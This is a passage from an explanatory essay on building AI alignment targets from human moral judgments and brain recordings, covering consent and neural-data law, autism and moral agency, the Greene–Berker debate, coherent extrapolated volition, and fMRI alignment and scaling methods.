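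Most of this work used GPT-4o or small models. In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 24 requests. Some were requests for help with masking, which means hiding neurodivergent traits to seem normal. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how much it encouraged masking.

| | No information about the user | Neurotype stated | Neurotype and instructions |
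|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Telling the models that the user was, say, autistic made almost no difference. The two models' scores for encouraging masking fell by 44% and 36% only when they were also given instructions, including one not to recommend imitating neurotypical people. So the fall mostly shows that the models follow instructions. The scores were already low, which suggests that the average answer encouraged masking only mildly. But users had to know what to ask for to get the better answers. Both models also now have successors that this benchmark hasn't tested.

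### What a participant agrees to

People who volunteer for a brain scan normally agree to a particular task, its risks and certain ways of sharing the data, and they can leave at any point. This protects them well against harm in the laboratory, but it wasn't designed for cases where their recordings help set the values of a product that millions of people use.

The scans that Karpov and colleagues trained on are in the public domain, so anyone may use them for any purpose, including commercial ones. The volunteers took part before 2013, when modern chatbots did not exist. Even if they agreed to public release, they can hardly have considered whether they wanted an AI to learn right and wrong from their scans.

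Withdrawing is also harder after a model has been trained on someone's data. A laboratory can delete its own copy of a scan, but it can't recall copies others have downloaded, and deleting the scan doesn't remove what the model has learned from it. To remove that, engineers would have to retrain the model without that person's data. If the data came from only six people, as in some of the language experiments, one withdrawal might noticeably change the AI's behaviour for everyone else.

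Removing names doesn't fully protect volunteers either. *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019) reported that software correctly matched 70 of 84 volunteers to photographs, using faces reconstructed from their head scans. Laboratories can make this attack much harder by removing the face from a scan before sharing it.

### Neural-data laws

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it, the first country to do so. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete recordings that a former senator, Guido Girardi, had made with one of its EEG headsets. Emotiv had kept the data for research. The court held that accepting a product's terms was not the same as consenting to research, and the same principle would apply to AI training.

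In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they use the data, but its definition covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people, so it might not cover a developer who only wants to learn what people value. California's definition has no such condition, but its law mainly gives people a right to limit what companies do with the data, so those who never object get less protection. Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025.

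These laws would affect Donoso's proposal to put EEG caps on paid raters. Colorado's privacy law doesn't cover people acting as employees, but California's does. Both states exempt properly anonymised data and much of the research that federal rules govern, so a company that trained on public laboratory scans would probably not be covered by either law.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for informed consent and mental privacy, and also covers other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements. It is much broader than the American laws but isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each government does with it.

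The Chilean and American rules let people keep their brain data out of a dataset, but they don't give anyone a right to be included or require developers to find out who is missing.

### Being counted without being exposed

To check whether an AI fits autistic people, a developer has to know which participants are autistic. That label may be the most dangerous item in a participant's file, because it could affect a job, an insurance application or a custody case. People who have already faced prejudice have the most reason to refuse.

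When people don't disclose a disability, it is hard to count who is missing. Phan and colleagues report that 21.1% of undergraduates in the United Kingdom declare a disability, compared with 7.7% of academic staff. Some disabled people never get academic jobs, and others have jobs but don't tell their employers. Similarly, if a dataset has few declared autistic participants, few autistic people may have taken part, or some may have taken part without saying they were autistic.

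People in small groups are also easier to identify. Karpov and colleagues' data include only two autistic women among 39 people, so a colleague or relative could recognize one of them if sex, age and diagnosis were published together. The dataset's public page omits diagnosis, which gives the women some protection but also prevents outsiders from checking the model. Giving under-represented people more weight would increase their influence, but a model that relied heavily on two people might also reveal more about them.

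Phan and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which autistic adults and parents of autistic children saw benefits in open data but wanted restrictions, because they worried about misuse and about strangers identifying participants. Controlled access is one way to address both concerns. A trusted body could hold the diagnoses, test a developer's model against them and report only how well it performed for each group, leaving out groups so small that their members might be identified. Participants could also approve each new use of their data and withdraw it until a set deadline before training.

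Carik and colleagues warn that fine-tuning models on neurodivergent people's data creates privacy risks. They used public posts without asking the people who wrote them, which is common in this kind of research, and paraphrased every quotation to make the writers harder to trace. Paraphrasing works for a published article, but not for a developer who needs people's original words to teach a model how they write.

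Brain recordings are even harder to disguise, and participants can't read through them beforehand and choose what to leave out. A written answer to a question about the woman with the coffee reveals less and doesn't require anyone to lie still. Developers who offered that option would hear from people who can't be scanned and from people who would rather not be.

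## Can a brain difference show whose moral judgment is better?

Screening rules leave people out of brain datasets without anyone intending it. An engineer could also leave people out on purpose, because their brains seem to lack something that good moral judgment requires. The argument would go like this:

1. People in a certain group lack a brain process that other people have.
2. Sound moral judgment requires that process.
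3. So people in this group have unsound moral judgment.
4. Unsound judgments should not shape an alignment target.
5. So this group's judgments should not shape the target.

The autistic adults Koster-Hale and colleagues scanned might seem to be such a group. Their RTPJ patterns didn't distinguish accidents from deliberate harm, so an engineer might conclude that they can't properly judge the woman with the coffee. Premise 1 is already doubtful because those scans can show so little. But even if a perfect scanner confirmed it, the engineer would still have to defend premise 2, which combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about morality.

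The claim about knowledge is that people without the process can't work out what the woman believed. Researchers can test this by asking them, and the autistic adults' ratings suggest that they did take beliefs into account. The moral claim is that blame should depend on what someone believed. Most people accept this to some extent, but Mira and Tom disagree about how much belief should matter, and we can't settle that by measuring their brains.

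We know that people need a working visual cortex to read print because we can check what they read aloud against the words on the page. To show in the same way that sound judgment needs a certain RTPJ pattern, we would first have to know how much blame the woman deserves. If we knew that, we wouldn't need the scan to decide whose judgment is better.

People can also use the same argument to exclude almost anyone. Someone who thinks good judgment requires feeling for victims could exclude Mira for her weaker insula response, and someone who thinks it requires close attention to beliefs could exclude Tom for his weaker RTPJ response.

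### Autism and moral agency

Some philosophers have argued that autism impairs moral judgment. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) describes Barnbaum's view that autistic people lack moral capacity and so fall outside the moral community. Nathan Stout makes the milder claim that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgment. Both views start from the idea that we have to understand other people to know what is good for them. The essay's autistic author considers this too simple, and uses the title to ask the same question about neurotypical people.

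*Autism, empathy and moral agency* (Kennett, 2002) uses autism to argue that morality doesn't depend on empathy. According to Kennett, autistic people lack empathy, as psychopathic people do, but many of them care deeply about right and wrong. So a lack of empathy can't explain why psychopathic people are amoral, as many people think it does. Kennett concluded that morality depends instead on "reverence for reason", which includes recognising that other people's interests give us reasons to act, just as our own do. This view is closer to Kant's, which bases morality on reason, than to Hume's, which bases it on sympathy.

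Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that autistic people and people with psychopathy lack different things. In one experiment, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough, they responded just as often. In another, autistic people had trouble working out what people in photographs were feeling, but once the researchers told them, they reacted about as emotionally as anyone else. Bollard concludes that affective empathy is largely intact in autism and impaired in psychopathy, and that this empathy helps explain why autistic people act morally.

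Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, argues that moral agents don't need to share other people's feelings. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first may have to suppress that kind of empathy to do the job well. In Driver's view, moral agents need to care about doing the right thing and be able to reflect on their feelings and correct them when they are biased or out of proportion. Autistic people can do both, even if they sometimes have trouble finding out what others want.

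These philosophers agree that autistic people can be moral agents, but each would write premise 2 differently. A rule that required shared feeling would exclude Driver's doctor, at least while the doctor was working. Driver's own requirement seems the most plausible because it explains why we would trust that doctor. We check whether someone meets it mainly by watching what they do. The autistic participants who turned down ill-gotten money in Hu and colleagues' experiment gave good evidence of this kind.

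### Are some intuitions unreliable?

A more careful version of the argument would exclude judgments produced by an unreliable process, rather than exclude certain people. Its best-known defender is Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who studies the trolley problem. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. According to Greene's dual-process theory, an automatic emotional reaction makes people refuse to push, while slower, conscious reasoning leads them to divert the trolley.

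Refusing to push is typical of deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Diverting the trolley to save more lives is typical of consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes and includes utilitarianism. Greene thinks the research gives us reason to distrust deontological intuitions in particular.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, rejects three quick arguments that a brain difference can show whose moral judgment is better. The first is that emotions are less reliable than reasoning, but this needs support, since many philosophers think emotions help us notice what matters. The second is that emotional reactions are crude shortcuts. We can identify bad shortcuts in probability because we know the right answers, but people dispute the right answers in ethics. The third is that emotional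 reactions evolved for life in small groups, but evolution presumably shaped our consequentialist intuitions too.

Berker thinks Greene has a better argument. According to this argument, deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which makes no moral difference, so we shouldn't trust those intuitions.

Berker's main objection is that this argument doesn't depend on the brain data. The argument would be just as strong if nobody knew that emotion was involved. It depends only on which features of a situation influence people's judgments and whether those features are morally relevant, and we can't determine moral relevance by scanning brains.

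Berker also doubts that closeness is what people respond to. In a case invented by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant turntable. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will crush a bystander. That harm is close and personal, yet Kamm thinks pushing is permissible.

Even an ideal brain finding would do little to show whose moral judgment is better. Berker imagines that a brain region which is active whenever we make an obvious logical mistake is also active when we judge that killing babies is wrong. We would keep that judgment and assume that the region has more than one function. If we then found that a moral intuition did rest on a logical mistake, we should give it up because of the mistake, and the scan would only have suggested where to look for it.

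### Greene's answer

Greene replied in unfinished notes, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010). He agrees that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from science alone, but argues that science can still help us reach one. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we also need the moral premise that juries should ignore race. But without the research, we might not know that juries were failing to do so.

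Greene applies the same reasoning to an experiment in which separate groups of people judged different versions of the footbridge case.

| What the person on the bridge does | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes the stranger by hand | 31% |
| Pushes the stranger with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

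People were about twice as likely to approve of the killing when the killer used a switch. Hardly anyone would argue that killing with one's muscles is worse than killing with a switch, so at least one irrelevant factor seems to affect these judgments.

This is a good answer to the charge that science contributes nothing to the argument. But the experiment needed only a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that brain data are important. Greene largely accepts this, and says that brain data matter mainly because they support the dual-process theory, which other evidence also supports. Königs (2018), in *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, asks whether Greene's argument needs even that theory.

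The experiment also can't show which answer is right. It gives us a reason to treat the hand and the switch alike, but we could do that by approving both killings or condemning both. Greene thinks the evidence counts more heavily against deontology. Counting deaths can't explain why people treat the cases differently, since one person dies and five survive in all of them. Greene also reports that people became more consequentialist after working on tricky maths problems, which teach them to distrust their first answer.

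A deontologist can reply that counting deaths ignores something important, such as the fact that each person has a separate life that others have no right to use up. Berker points out that this returns us to the old disagreement between the two theories. Greene concedes that deontology could be right in general and our intuitions could apply it imperfectly. Greene's later paper, *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), still concludes that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

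Engineers can use Greene's method without accepting that conclusion. Most people would probably agree, for example, that graphic wording doesn't change what someone deserves, so engineers could try to remove the effect it had on autistic adults in the 2023 study of accidents. They would have to look for such effects in everyone, though, because testing only autistic people would miss the mistakes other people make.

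### Brain damage as a loss or a cure

People with vmPFC damage approve of killing one person to save several more often than other people do. A utilitarian could say that the injury removed a bias, because horror no longer stops these patients from choosing to save more lives. A deontologist could say that it removed their ability to feel why the killing is wrong. The two could agree about every scan and every answer the patients gave and still disagree about whether the patients' judgment is better.

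Greene uses these patients as evidence that deontological judgments depend on emotion. Berker finds it awkward to rely on them and then, in effect, urge the rest of us to be more like them, since many people with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Berker also cites the objection that the patients had damage in part of the dlPFC, which Greene associates with reasoning. If that is right, the damage may have affected their reasoning as well as their emotions.

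The disastrous decisions show that the injury does harm, but not that it makes every judgment worse. For example, a judge who lost the ability to recognise faces would have a harder life but might sentence famous people more fairly.

Damage to the vmPFC makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for others, but McCormick and colleagues found that damage to the hippocampus makes them less willing. If a judgment were wrong whenever brain damage made it more common, it would be wrong both to make the sacrifice and to refuse. So the fact that an injury makes people more likely to reach a judgment doesn't tell us whether that judgment is right.

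The same injury could also improve one judgment and worsen another. Patients with vmPFC damage judge failed murder attempts less harshly than other people do. Many utilitarians would call that a mistake, because condemning failed attempts helps prevent successful ones. A utilitarian engineer might therefore want to copy these patients' answers about trolley problems but not about failed murder attempts, and would need moral arguments to decide which answers to keep.

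### Counting someone's interests and copying their dispositions

Even if we have good reason to think that someone's moral judgment is poor, it doesn't follow that an AI may ignore that person. People can have a claim to have their interests counted, which means that an AI should give weight to their pain, health, freedom and plans. This is different from a claim to have an AI copy their dispositions, so that it judges and reacts as they do. A baby has a strong claim to have its interests counted, but no claim to have an AI copy its attitude to sharing. Conversely, someone might want an AI to copy Gandhi's dispositions, although it can no longer do anything for him.

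In the electric shock experiment by Crockett and colleagues, the price people demanded for a shock to themselves was evidence of how bad the shock was for them, while the price they demanded for shocking a stranger reflected how they treat others. A prisoner might want 40p for each shock to himself but only 2p for each shock to a stranger. An AI could give weight to the 40p in any decision that affects him and still refuse to learn from the 2p how to treat other people.

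A strong signal in the ventral striatum might mean that an answer would be good for the rater, or that the rater enjoys seeing someone else lose. RLHB's single reward term can't distinguish between the two.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* makes a similar distinction about animals. We may have a duty to care about the welfare of other mammals, but it doesn't follow that their preferences should help decide the future, because some of those preferences might horrify us. The article also warns that the people who build an AI could use this reasoning to exclude everyone else from that decision while promising to care about their welfare.

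That danger is serious because people who have no influence over an AI depend on others to judge what is good for them. A neurotypical designer might consider an autistic person's interest in company but overlook their interest in being left alone. Engineers should therefore be much more reluctant to disregard what people say about their own lives than what they say about how they would treat others.

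### What people would want after reflection

Engineers who want to copy human dispositions still have to decide whose to copy, and whether to copy them unchanged. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown and learned more together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes largely agreed.

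In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond he wants. In another, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become less hateful. Yudkowsky would have the AI act on what Fred would want if he were less hateful.

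The best argument for this approach is that it corrects people by standards they already hold, without excluding anyone because of a diagnosis. Tom might blame the woman with the coffee less if he learned someone else had filled the sugar jar with poison. Mira might blame her more if she realised she had hardly thought about the friend. But a brain recording captures a reaction at one moment, and the person might reject that reaction after thinking about it.

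Nobody knows how to calculate what people would want after so much reflection. According to Arbital, even terms such as "know more" may depend on values, and the method is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

An idea in evolutionary psychology, the psychological unity of humankind, gives some reason to hope that people would agree. It holds that all humans share the same complex mental machinery because such machinery depends on many genes. Suppose a mental ability needed six genes and each gene was present, independently, in a tenth of people. Only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. Each gene has to become common before selection can strongly favour others that depend on it, so by the time a complex ability is complete, almost everyone has it.

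For this reason, nearly everyone probably inherits the mechanisms for pity, but it doesn't follow that everyone feels pity equally strongly. A mutation or an injury can damage these mechanisms, and upbringing can affect how they develop. Natural selection can also preserve several temperaments if each does best when it is rare. Even people with identical motives can come into conflict, as when two people both want to be in charge.

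Reflection also doesn't guarantee that the majority will leave other people alone. Yudkowsky worries that infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not want to be "rescued" if an AI considered only their own extrapolated wishes. He also mentions autistic people, and would let humanity's combined wishes decide whether everyone may go their own way. He calls this an open moral question and doesn't propose changing autistic people. But a neurotypical majority could still conclude, after long reflection, that autistic people need rescuing from autism.

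### Everyone, people who care, or the best people?

Whether or not an AI extrapolates people's wishes, someone has to decide whose wishes or judgments it starts from. Arbital argues for including everyone alive, even young children and people in remote tribes who have never heard of AI. All of them will live in the future the AI shapes, and ignoring people because they have no power seems especially unfair. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary that people might accept without a fight. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that others could argue just as well for including the dead or for giving more weight to people with more influence.

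The debate about autism gives another reason to include everyone. Philosophers were prepared to exclude autistic people from the moral community because they supposedly lacked empathy, and Bollard's evidence suggests that these philosophers misunderstood what autistic people lack. A rule of including everyone protects people from such mistakes.

But "everyone" includes people who would be glad to hurt others. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would care about kindness even after reflection. The other 80% might then let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital describes a fallback to guard against this. If the people who contributed to the project would find the result unacceptable, the AI would start again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that involve using unchecked power with no concern for others. People who think it is fine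 to ignore others' wishes would have little ground to object to this exclusion.

Engineers can't observe what someone would do with unlimited power, so they would need a behavioural test of concern for others, such as the choices about shocks. The strongest argument for such a test is that it directly measures how people treat each other. An autistic person with an unusual RTPJ pattern could pass, as could someone with psychopathic traits who reliably refused to hurt strangers for money.

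Even a good test would exclude many people it shouldn't. Suppose that 1% of people have no concern for others, and that a test identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, it would exclude 90 who lack concern and 495 who don't. Some of those 495 might have misunderstood the instructions. A callous person who wanted influence over the AI would also have a good reason to fake concern.

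Others would rather copy moral exemplars. People learning medicine or music study those who do it well, and morality may be similar. Yudkowsky mentions this as a fallback if including everyone fails, and imagines a civilisation of genetically varied people from "the 99% niceness bracket". Copying such people might avoid much ordinary cruelty and still preserve some human variety.

People choose exemplars by the standards they already have. In an Arbital example, the ancient Greeks build a powerful AI and tell it to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would presumably have chosen great warriors as exemplars. Yudkowsky also warns against trying one group after another until the results please the programmers, and would allow about three attempts.

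### Human judgment is not the ceiling

All of these proposals start from human judgment, but humans may share faults that would remain whichever people an AI learned from. In Greene's example, we feel a strong duty to save a child drowning in front of us, but little duty to save a distant child whom we could help at the same cost. If nearly everyone reacts this way, an AI trained on people's reactions would learn to neglect distant children, even if the people it learned from had very different neurotypes.

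Greene compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Our automatic reactions work well on problems we have learned to handle by trial and error, through our own experience, our culture or our ancestors' genes. They are much less likely to work on new problems such as global warming, which call for conscious reasoning. An AI that serves millions of people will face many new problems, so quick reactions recorded in a brain scanner may be a poor guide.

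Not everyone accepts this picture. Greene (2017) discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's view that intuitions can be flexible and intelligent because they draw on a lifetime of experience. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of an unfamiliar problem. The notion is hard to apply because a problem can be new in one way and familiar in another. For example, earlier generations never had to decide whether a chatbot may deceive a million people for their own good, but people have a lot of experience with lies.

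An AI might eventually reason about such problems better than any human, but we would still need a way to recognise that. Yudkowsky argues that people who think humanity is too rotten to learn from must be comparing it with something better, and that their idea of something better came from a human mind. An AI can therefore start from human judgment without being limited to it.

For example, an AI might show Tom that he blames people more for accidents when the description is gory. Tom could agree that this makes no sense and change his mind, and he could check for himself that his judgment had improved. If the AI instead told them that the woman with the coffee deserves exactly 2.6 out of 4, for reasons no human could follow, neither Tom nor Mira could tell whether it was wiser than they are or mistaken.

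## What happens when brain signals are averaged or compared?

Suppose engineers have decided whose judgments an AI should start from and want to learn them from brain recordings. To combine Mira's scan with Tom's, they have to work out which activity in her brain corresponds to which activity in his, and then how large a response in his brain counts for as much as a given response in hers. Neuroscientists have good partial solutions to the matching problem. Economists were already arguing about the problem of scale in the 1930s, long before brain scanning.

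### Fitting every brain to one map

Most laboratories start with anatomical normalisation. Software shifts, turns and resizes a picture of the person's brain to roughly fit a template, then stretches and squeezes it locally to line up the folds as closely as possible. It makes the same changes to the fMRI data, so that a coordinate refers to about the same place in everyone. The template that Hopp and colleagues used for the wrongness decoder is an average of 152 people's brains.

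Warping each brain to fit a shared template matches the shapes of brains, but not necessarily what each spot does. According to *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026), no template captures every detail of a brain's folds, and a function doesn't always sit in the same place relative to them. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds that warping loses information. Many laboratories then blur the scans so that slightly misplaced responses overlap. Blurring preserves large patches of activity but smears out fine patterns, such as those that Koster-Hale and colleagues used to distinguish accidents from deliberate harm.

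### How an average can read people backwards

Suppose 100 people read stories about poisonings in a scanner. In 80 of them, a deliberate poisoning produces a pattern p in some small region, and an accidental one produces −p, the same pattern with every rise and fall reversed. The other 20 distinguish the two kinds of story just as clearly, but with the patterns the other way round. The average response to a deliberate poisoning is then

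(80 × p + 20 × (−p)) / 100 = 0.6p

An engineer builds a decoder from this average, using the pattern's value at each voxel as that voxel's weight. The decoder labels a story "deliberate" if the weighted sum of a person's voxel signals is positive and "accident" if it is negative. If the region has four voxels and p is (1, −1, 1, −1), a deliberate poisoning scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 in the 80 people and −2.4 in the 20. The decoder therefore labels every story correctly for the 80 people and incorrectly for the other 20. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but that figure doesn't show that all the errors concern the same people.

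The problem is harder to notice in a less extreme case. Suppose the 20 people represent a deliberate poisoning with q, a pattern as strong as p but unrelated to it. The average is now 0.8p + 0.2q, and a deliberate poisoning scores 3.2 in the majority and 0.8 in the minority. The score has the correct sign for everyone, but the minority's scores are a quarter of the size, so noise will obscure them more often. Anyone who used the size of the score to measure strength of feeling would also conclude that these 20 people care less.

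### Rotating each brain into a common space

Hyperalignment tries to solve this by matching what brains do instead of where they do it. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe how it works. Everyone watches the same film in a scanner. Each person's data form a table, B, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each voxel. A row with 500 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 500 dimensions, so the whole film becomes a cloud of points. For each person i, the method finds a rotation R_i that brings their cloud as close as possible to the group's average, M:

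choose the R_i to minimise Σ ‖B_i R_i − M‖, where M = (1/N) Σ B_i R_i

Here N is the number of people, and ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of a difference between two tables. R_i can rotate or reflect a cloud but can't stretch it, so the distance between any two moments stays the same. Each column of the new table is a weighted mixture of a person's voxels instead of a single voxel, and the weights differ from person to person.

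This fixes the problem in the example with the 100 readers. Because they all read the same stories, the method can detect that the 20 people show −p whenever the 80 show p, and it flips the sign of the 20 people's signals. The average becomes p, and the decoder gets every story right for everyone.

Hyperalignment produces large gains with real data. In one test, researchers tried to identify which part of a film someone was watching by comparing that person's brain activity with other people's. They succeeded 1.0% of the time after anatomical normalisation and 13.7% after hyperalignment, compared with less than 0.1% expected from guessing. Haxby and colleagues also report that rotations learned from a film work in unrelated experiments, while those learned from a narrow set of stimuli often don't.

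The procedure has to start with somebody's brain, so *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* used an arbitrarily chosen person as the first reference. It then aligned the others one at a time, averaging each one in, and finally aligned everyone again to the average. Who comes first matters less than it might seem. If the first person were one of the 20, the method would turn everybody towards −p, and a decoder built on −p would work just as well.

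Averaging is more of a concern. If 20 people respond very differently to two stories and 80 respond to both in the same way, the average difference across all 100 is only a fifth of the difference in those 20. *A cortical surface template for human neuroscience* describes a template that researchers designed to reflect a group's central tendency. That is sensible for studying what brains have in common, but the central tendency of a mostly neurotypical group will be mostly neurotypical.

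Some newer methods can correct only certain kinds of reversal. Barbarant and colleagues' method pairs locations in one brain with locations in another, using a cost that combines two considerations:

cost = (1 − α) × difference in response + α × distance between the locations

It worked best with α between 0 and 1, so both considerations helped. The method then predicts activity in one brain as a weighted average of activity in the other. This can move a response to a neighbouring spot, which could fix the four-voxel example, because swapping neighbouring voxels turns −p into p. But it can't turn a rise into a fall. If deliberate harm raised activity throughout a region in 80 people and lowered it in 20, predictions for the 20 based on the 80 would still have the wrong sign.

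### The same code or the same opinion?

These methods learn from people's responses to the same input, on the assumption that those responses are similar. *Predicting pediatric anxiety from the temporal pole using neural responses* states this assumption before aligning children's responses to angry and fearful faces. The assumption is reasonable for telling a face from a house but much riskier for moral judgment, where people can understand a story equally well and disagree about it.

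Suppose that all 100 people use the same code, with p for "this is wrong" and −p for "this is fine". They read about a broken promise, which 80 of them condemn and 20 excuse. The scans look the same as before, with p in 80 people and −p in 20. If engineers fit the rotations to stories like this one, hyperalignment will flip the patterns of the 20, and the decoder will classify all 100 people as condemning the broken promise. The correction worked when the minority used a different code, but here it erases their disagreement.

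Engineers can reduce this risk by learning the rotations from something else, such as a long film, and then applying them to moral stories. A single rotation has to fit thousands of moments in the film, so a few moments of disagreement can't flip it. Another version of hyperalignment needs no shared input, because it matches voxels by how their activity rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain. Both approaches can still fail. For example, someone who looked away from the faces throughout the film might get a poor rotation for reasons unrelated to morality.

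The engineers could also match people by their own ratings. They would line up Mira's responses to the acts she rates 4 with Tom's responses to the acts he rates 4, even if the acts differ. This preserves their disagreements about particular acts, but it assumes a 4 means the same thing to both.

Rotation can't create a distinction that a person's brain response lacks. If accidental and deliberate harm produce identical patterns in someone's RTPJ, the distance between the patterns is zero and stays zero after any rotation. The autistic adults in Koster-Hale and colleagues' experiment may be an example. Engineers would then have to find the distinction in another region or rely on what these adults say, since their ratings did distinguish the two kinds of harm.

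A more flexible method could magnify tiny differences until they looked like a distinction, but those differences might only be noise. *Duala* (2026) warns that flexible methods can also distort the categories in a new person's data if they map people into a shared space without using the same stimuli.

### What the shared response model leaves out

A related method, the shared response model, separates what people have in common from everything else. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, write each person's data as

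X_i = W_i S + E_i

X_i is person i's data, with a row for each voxel and a column for each moment. S is a small set of features that rise and fall over time in the same way for everyone. W_i translates those features into person i's voxels, and E_i is the part of X_i that W_iS doesn't account for. The method chooses S and the W_i to make the E_i as small as possible, while keeping the columns of each W_i perpendicular and equal in length. In one test, Chen's team reduced 813 voxels to 50 features. The two halves of the group then resembled each other 33% more closely than they did after heavy blurring.

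The improvement comes partly from leaving out E_i, which contains a lot of noise but can also contain information an engineer might want. Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) note in *BrainIAK*, a guide to software for such analyses, that activity specific to one person can reflect that person's memories and interpretation as well as physiological noise.

Chen's team tested how much the remainder matters. Forty people listened to a fifteen-minute story that could be interpreted in two ways. Beforehand, half had received background information favouring one interpretation, and half had received information favouring the other. Questionnaires showed that the groups understood the story equally well but interpreted it differently. The researchers then tried to tell from the brain data which group a person was in.

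| Part of the data | Share of people classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All of it | 72% |
| Only the response shared by all 40 people | 54% |
| What remains after removing that shared response | 70% |
| Only what each group's members share, after removing the response shared by all 40 | 82% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the response shared by everyone (S) contained almost no information about how people had understood the story. An engineer who trained a reward on S would discard the part of the data in which the two groups differed. The fall from 72% to 54% is large, even though the exact percentages are uncertain. The standard errors are 4 to 6 points, and the team reached 82% after trying several settings.

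The same model also found what the members of each group had in common, so it doesn't have to hide disagreement. But using it this way requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the researchers knew only because they had assigned the groups themselves. Nobody assigns people to neurotypes or moral outlooks, and engineers who ran the model separately for autistic and neurotypical people would still miss any disagreement within each group.

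Hyperalignment can preserve these differences. Haxby and colleagues report that people's brains look more alike after hyperalignment, but that the remaining differences are more consistent across datasets. This was true in 82% of the small areas tested. Researchers could also use these differences to predict cognitive traits such as general intelligence better than before. Good matching can therefore make it easier to see how Mira differs from Tom, if engineers keep the differences rather than averaging straight away.

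### Whose signal is bigger?

Ordinary hyperalignment doesn't change the size of each person's responses. The version in *Through their eyes* also multiplies each person's data by a scale factor, c, chosen to bring the data as close as possible to the target. This scaling is harmless when the goal is to identify what picture someone is looking at. But if the signal reflects people's values, c partly determines how much influence each person has, and an engineer could set it without realising that this was a choice about fairness.

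There is no neutral value for c, because fMRI has no natural unit that works across people. The raw numbers depend on the scanner, its settings and the position of the head. Researchers usually convert them into percentage changes from a baseline, but a 1% change doesn't represent the same amount of nerve activity in everyone. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists differences in people's blood vessels among the obstacles to matching their scans. A simple model of one person's signal has two steps:

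signal = baseline + g × nerve activity

nerve activity = k × value to the person

Here g depends mainly on blood vessels and the scanner, while k is how much activity the person's brain produces for a given amount of value. The scan reveals only the product of g and k. If Tom's signal is twice as large as Mira's, he may care twice as much, he may have more responsive blood vessels, or his brain may produce more activity for the same degree of concern.

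Suppose engineers record Mira's and Tom's brain signals as they read two answers about the woman with the coffee. Answer A excuses her and answer B blames her.

| | A: excuse | B: blame | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's signal | 2 | 1 | |
| Tom's signal | 1 | 2.5 | |
| Total | 3 | 3.5 | Blame |
| Total with Tom's signal halved | 2.5 | 2.25 | Excuse |
| Total with each person's range set to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

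Mira prefers A by 1 unit and Tom prefers B by 1.5, so B wins. If the engineers learn that Tom's blood vessels double his signal, they will halve it, and A wins. If they instead set each person's lowest signal to 0 and highest to 1, A and B tie. Each method gives a different result, although neither person's preferences have changed.

The baseline doesn't affect the result, since adding 10 to both of Tom's signals would raise both totals equally. Only the scale matters, and the result changes if Tom's signals shrink to less than two thirds of their recorded size.

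### Robbins and Harsanyi

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins argued that we have no way to test whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another. We can observe what each of them chooses, but neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins considered a biological test, but replied that testing two people's blood would measure their blood, not their satisfaction. This objection fits fMRI well, since fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen.

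In a later article, Robbins recalled a story about an official who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this and preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he thought this was an ethical assumption, because no one could prove scientifically that the Brahmin was wrong.

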